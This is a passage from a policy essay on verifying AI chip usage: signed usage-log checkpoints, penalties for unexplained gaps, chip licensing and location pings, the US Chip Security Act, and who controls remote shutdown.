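On an AI chip without permanent memory, the Verifier's records would have to replace the counter. Suppose the Verifier has accepted the head A100, the Owner's disk fails, and the newest backup ends at entry 80. The Owner asks to restore the backup, and the Verifier sends a signed permit containing a fresh random number from the chip, A100, and the three hashes that combine to form A100 (for entries 1–64, 65–96 and 97–100). With these hashes, the chip can continue the Merkle tree without entries 81 to 100. It records the permit as entry 101, and its next head correctly extends A100. The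 Verifier would have to store the three hashes in advance, which takes 96 bytes.

Any remaining fork would then come from a restore the Verifier had not approved. That restore could still be an accident, because a server can load an old backup automatically, as Venafi's did. A permit wouldn't show what was in the lost entries, so an Owner could run a forbidden job, damage the disk and ask for a restore. The Verifier should therefore count the lost time against the yearly budget and look for sites that request unusually many permits.

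### What should follow an alarm

If only one alarm in 200 is real, the first response has to take little effort. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. To clarify a gap, the Owner could send the server's error codes and repair records. Large Owners may already collect much of this data. Meta's diagnostic tool gathers data from every GPU in a job every 5 to 20 seconds, and it correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers deliberately caused. An Owner could forge such records, but would have to do so for thousands of gaps, and an inspector could compare a random sample with the hardware.

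Honest Owners won't always have an explanation ready. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues found that more than 10% of incidents gave no clear sign of their cause, and engineers needed over an hour and a half to diagnose one stalled job. Salpekar and colleagues listed the cause as unknown in only 1% of cases, though some of their investigations took days. At these rates, an honest Owner with 80 failures a day couldn't readily explain between one and nine of them. Allowing a week to explain an incident would be fairer than allowing an hour, and an occasional "cause unknown" should be acceptable.

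Baker and colleagues next propose a focused investigation, in which the Verifier temporarily checks the suspicious site more often. A site with too many gaps could receive more random challenges and a shorter offline window, which would be a small burden for an honest Owner with a reliable network. A fork justifies sending an inspector at once, because forks should be rare and the cause may still be visible. A drive stuck in read-only mode, for example, would support the Owner's account.

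If doubts remain, the Verifier could ask for more revealing tests or let people examine the Owner's records directly. Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases. At the $2 an hour they assume for an H100, switching off this site for one day would waste about $4.8 million of computing.

They also suggest partial penalties to deter an Owner from combining many ambiguous violations into a serious one. Suppose the Verifier charged $20 for every chip-hour the Owner failed to explain. An honest site with 12-hour outages that couldn't explain 1% of them would pay about $560,000 a year. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would cost the Owner an extra $56 million if inspectors rejected all its excuses. That might deter a small company, but probably not a government or a leading AI developer.

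Baker and colleagues note that if an Owner refuses to cooperate, a Verifier could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, refusing would be a cheating Owner's best response to every alarm. But if applied too broadly, the rule would punish Owners for unreliable equipment, and a dishonest Verifier could exploit it by making unreasonable demands.

The presumption should depend on what the Owner can do. An Owner whose disk has broken may be unable to produce log entries, but can still admit an inspector, hand over the disk or let someone test the chip. Refusing all three is much better evidence of guilt than a missing log.

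Military sites are harder to judge, because their Owners may have other secrets to protect. It may be better to treat refusal at these sites as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues also suggest. The treaty body could then impose a penalty without claiming that the site had trained a forbidden model.

The rules should also reward early warnings. While a group of certificate logs was still answering requests, Rowley (2022) warned in *Yeti CT log database issue* that a database problem would probably destroy them if the machine restarted. If a chip Owner gave a similar warning, the Verifier could collect a new checkpoint before the restart. The Owner could then no longer erase anything logged before that checkpoint without creating a fork.

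## Is detection enough?

Remote checkpointing doesn't stop an Owner from running a forbidden job and erasing the record. It can only give the Verifier evidence afterwards, so it can replace prevention only if the prospect of that evidence keeps the Owner from trying. This argument from deterrence rests on four premises:

1. The Owner fears exposure.
2. The evidence arrives before the harm.
3. A penalty follows the evidence.
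4. The signing key stays secret, so only the chip can have signed the log.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to the Owner. Let *q* be the chance that the Verifier catches the Owner and a penalty *L* follows. If the Owner keeps the model either way, cheating pays on average unless:

L > $1 billion / q

If the Owner loses the model as well as paying the penalty, the gain comes only with probability 1 − *q*, and cheating pays unless:

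L > $1 billion × (1 − q) / q

| Chance of evidence | Chance of a penalty, given evidence | *q* | Penalty needed if the Owner keeps the model | Penalty needed if the Owner loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90% | $1.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $4 billion | $3 billion |
| 90% | 20% | 18% | $5.6 billion | $4.6 billion |

The Verifier finds far more cheats in the last row than in the middle row, but deterring cheating takes a larger penalty there because so few cheats are punished. A bigger budget for prosecutors might deter more cheating than better checkpoints would.

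The "covert adversary" in Shavit's proposal, which breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, is an Owner for whom *L* is much larger than any gain. Many companies probably fit this description. A cloud company, for example, would lose its business if it could no longer get chips.

### States that accept exposure

A government is harder to deter because it may value a powerful model more than it fears any penalty a treaty body can impose. For example, by November 2026, Iran's referral to the UN Security Council had not restored the access IAEA inspectors needed.

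A state has a reason to hide its cheating while a treaty lasts. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they can't trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. A state caught cheating would therefore lose the benefit of its rivals' restraint. It no longer has this reason to hide if it gets so far ahead that it doesn't care what its rivals do, or if it expects the treaty to collapse anyway.

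Even if the risk of detection doesn't deter cheating, evidence of cheating is useful to the other side if it comes early enough to act on. A government that learns of cheating in the second week of a four-month training run can start its own run, impose sanctions or leave the treaty.

### A model that outlasts the evidence

Late evidence is a bigger problem for AI than for uranium. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can take it away, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. At two bytes per weight, a model with 280 billion weights takes up 560 gigabytes, which fits on one disk, so an Owner who expects an inspection can keep copies in several countries. Inspectors could delete the copy in the data centre and still not know whether others remain.

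In the earlier example, detection takes eight days. In that time, a run of 10^26 operations would be 7% complete on 10,000 chips and 69% complete on 100,000. On a million chips, it would have finished almost a week before detection.

On the other hand, a model does no harm while it is only stored on a disk. Serving it to millions of people takes many chips, which the Verifier also monitors. Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would allow wide deployment only after an evaluation of the model's risks. The Verifier could still enforce that rule if its evidence came a month late.

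Detection couldn't stop a small group from using the model to help design a weapon. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model's 560 gigabytes of weights. Detection is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on yearly computing or mass deployment than a ban on ever creating a certain kind of model.

### Whether anyone enforces the rule

US export controls show that evidence of a violation does not always lead to punishment. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that indictments and investigative journalism had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.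 Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, mapped smuggling routes that were still active and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS's resources are so limited that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible. Feldgoise doesn't expect BIS to stop all smuggling, and describes its goal as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings. Checking chips' locations would raise smugglers' costs, but he calls the size of the deterrent effect "unknowable".

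If chips need licences to run, the Verifier could make the penalty automatic by refusing to renew a chip's licence, without waiting for a court. But in the earlier example, only about one gap in 200 came from cheating, so cutting off every chip with an unexplained gap would mostly punish honest Owners. An automatic penalty makes more sense for a chip that has sent nothing for months.

### Chips that never report again

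A smuggler has no reason to send checkpoints. If nothing else restricts the chip, it works just as well without them, and the Verifier receives nothing once the chip is diverted. Feldgoise notes that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. A registry of chips could show who last held one legally, but that company might have been set up to smuggle chips and since dissolved.

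Deterrence is weak here because the Verifier doesn't know whom to punish. If a chip stops working by itself, the Verifier doesn't need to find the smuggler. A smuggler gets at most a week of work from a chip that needs a new licence every week, unless an accomplice can keep obtaining licences. Ansari also describes "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Neither remedy works on chips that went missing before it was installed. A manufacturer might be able to add licensing in a firmware update, but smugglers would have good reason not to install it.

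### A stolen signing key

Checkpoints are convincing because only the chip can sign them, but anyone who steals the chip's key can sign any history for it. A false log could extend every head the Verifier has accepted and include every random number it sends, while the real chip does something else. The Verifier would never see a fork, because it would receive only one history.

Theft also weakens genuine evidence. An Owner shown two conflicting heads could claim that a thief had signed one of them. If thefts were known to happen, an investigator would have to take this claim seriously.

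Ansari calls the record of Intel's SGX, the protected area of the processor that LCM relied on, "cautionary" because researchers kept finding flaws in it. Replacing a weak part may also be difficult. Ansari reports a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that hardware needs replacing when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

If each chip generates its own key, stealing one key exposes only one chip, so an Owner who wanted to use 1,000 chips for a hidden run would need 1,000 keys. This is a strong defence if each theft requires separate work, but a poor one if all the chips share a flaw.

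The better reply is to collect some evidence that doesn't depend on keys. A false log can't change how much electricity the building used, or what the staff saw. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Only one relies on security features inside the chip. Two others use devices attached to the chips, to intercept data passing between them or to measure things like power. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work.

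Ansari argues that hardware for treaties should be tamper-evident, as IAEA verification is, rather than impossible to tamper with. This is a more realistic standard, but it assumes that an inspector will eventually look at the chip. It also works better against some opponents than others, and Ansari distinguishes companies, well-resourced non-state groups and governments. A company might hesitate to damage a seal that an inspector could check next month, but a government can keep the inspector out.

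### Four designs compared

A designer who doesn't trust deterrence can restrict the chip itself, either by making it wait for receipts, as Shavit's central server does, or by requiring periodic licences. In the version called offline licensing, the chip needs no constant connection, because the Owner can fetch each signed licence by network or courier. The chip checks the signature with a public key built in at the factory.

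The circuits needn't take up much of the chip. Ansari summarises Petrie's off-switch design, which spreads thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The table compares these approaches with plain checkpoints and with permanent counters on the chip. It assumes that the receipt design also requires contact at every start.

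| Design | Hidden at worst | If the Verifier is unreachable | Hardware needed | Power given to the Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints only | No limit from the log alone | The chip keeps working | Signing key and secure boot | Can accuse the Owner |
| Receipt required before work resumes | One reporting interval for each start | The chip stops at its next report | The same, with firmware that waits for receipts | Can stop any chip by withholding a receipt |
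| Periodic licences | All the work the licences allow | The chip works until its licence runs out | An allowance that resets to zero, or a permanent record of used licences | Can stop any chip by refusing a licence |
| Counters on the chip | What the erased entries said, but not how many there were | The chip keeps working | Permanent memory that the Owner can't reset | Can accuse the Owner |

Licences limit the amount of work but don't show what it was for. An Owner with a licence for a week of computing could use all of it for a forbidden job. Counters show that log entries are missing even if the chip was offline when the Owner erased them. They also give the Verifier no way to switch anything off, which makes them the most attractive of the four to an Owner who distrusts the Verifier. However, many accelerators probably lack the memory that counters need.

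A counter can also prevent rollback if the chip will not run with a log that ends too early. But a badly timed power cut would then lock an honest Owner's chip until someone investigated.

### Why designers combine them

It makes sense to combine the designs because their weaknesses differ. Suppose a chip needs a new licence every week and sends a checkpoint every hour. The licence caps the total work, and smuggled chips soon stop working. The checkpoints show what most of the work was, and a missing report alerts the Verifier within hours instead of at the next renewal.

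A mixed design can also slow chips down when their licences expire, instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which chips fall to 1% of their normal performance. At that speed, 100,000 chips would need 116 days to perform 10^25 operations. A commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, through which Intel controls access to features already present in the hardware.

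The choice also depends on the Owner. For domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, Ansari suggests using the performance counters that chips already have. These are cheap but are the weakest option against a determined cheat. For international verification, Ansari favours a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which oversees everything going into and out of the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but it creates a single point of failure, and published work hasn't yet established how much this design would slow the chip.

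### What exists in late 2026

None of the four designs is available as a complete system for AI chips. Of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed in April 2026, the ready ones mostly rely on records and people. They include cloud companies' billing records, on-site inspections and coarse monitoring of electricity use. A treaty would most need on-chip metering, off-switches and cryptographic proof of training, but Ansari graded all three "requires R&D", one step above "speculative", the lowest of the four grades.

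Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the work had begun in April 2026, enough would be in use some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari warns that such rules are practical only while a few companies make all the advanced chips, and that this period may not last much longer than the development work. Baker and colleagues expect that an Owner could get around both on-chip and attached devices until research has advanced substantially. The methods that rely on people could start sooner.

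Location checks are closer to use. The most promising kind times a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay *t*. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance to the chip is at most:

distance ≤ speed of light × t / 2

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Slowing the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A thief with the key could still answer from the approved site, so this method, like checkpoints, depends on that key staying secret.

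Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET assessed five kinds of location check for whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and these timed messages, or pings, passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure for the precision of pings as about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify a country but not a building.

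Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, but gave no start date. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. It assesses location using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

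A location check doesn't show what a chip has been computing. An Owner could keep every chip at its approved address and still erase a month of forbidden training from the logs. But a secure ping already has much of what a checkpoint needs, including a fresh random number, a signature from the chip and a server to receive the reply. If chips had usable logs, adding a 32-byte log head to each reply would turn the ping into a simple checkpoint.

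### The US Chip Security Act

Congress is considering location checks for export control. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The options described include pings and periodic audits at the customer's site, but none is a log of what the chip computed.

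Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which might give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The concern is reasonable, and predictable checkpoints have the same weakness.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia may have been more optimistic in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said the company's representatives had told him they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. CSET's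 assessment and Nvidia's own tool both make "infeasible" hard to defend for a basic location check. "Untested" is a fairer description of how well such a check would resist smugglers trying to defeat it.

By the end of November, Nvidia's public position had also changed. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the new compliance programme was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

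The bill is likely to become part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it along with two other bills restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text but were expected to within days. Faisal describes the chip security measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so negotiators apparently kept the choice between signals and audits.

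### Surveillance and remote shutdown

Supporters of location checks argue that the checks would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without them, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and generous exports that smugglers can exploit. The group also says that pings protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for an occasional ping accurate to 20 miles, which reveals little that isn't already in the sales records. The same claim would be much harder to defend for a usage log, because its entry counts alone can reveal a large training run.

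Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is a good argument against relying on location alone. It is also the best reason to want a record of how chips are used, though that would be more intrusive than tracking their location.

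Foreign buyers also worry that a chip that sends reports to Washington might one day accept commands from it. CSIS asks whether mandatory mechanisms would preserve global trust in US technology. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had denounced the measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. China's government would probably object to any tighter export control, but US rivals aren't the only ones worried about remote shutdown. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever controlled it would have leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

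Pings and audits don't switch chips off, but Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check before the chip can connect. Critics who expect location reporting to lead to remote control can reasonably cite that plan.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under a licensing scheme, a chip stops when it doesn't get a licence, so if three governments must all sign each one, any of them can shut down every chip by refusing. If two of the three signatures are enough, two governments would have to refuse. Alternatively, chips could run until several governments jointly order them to stop. This protects honest Owners better, but a dishonest Owner could block the order. Ansari found proposals for sharing this authority between countries, but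 no detailed designs.
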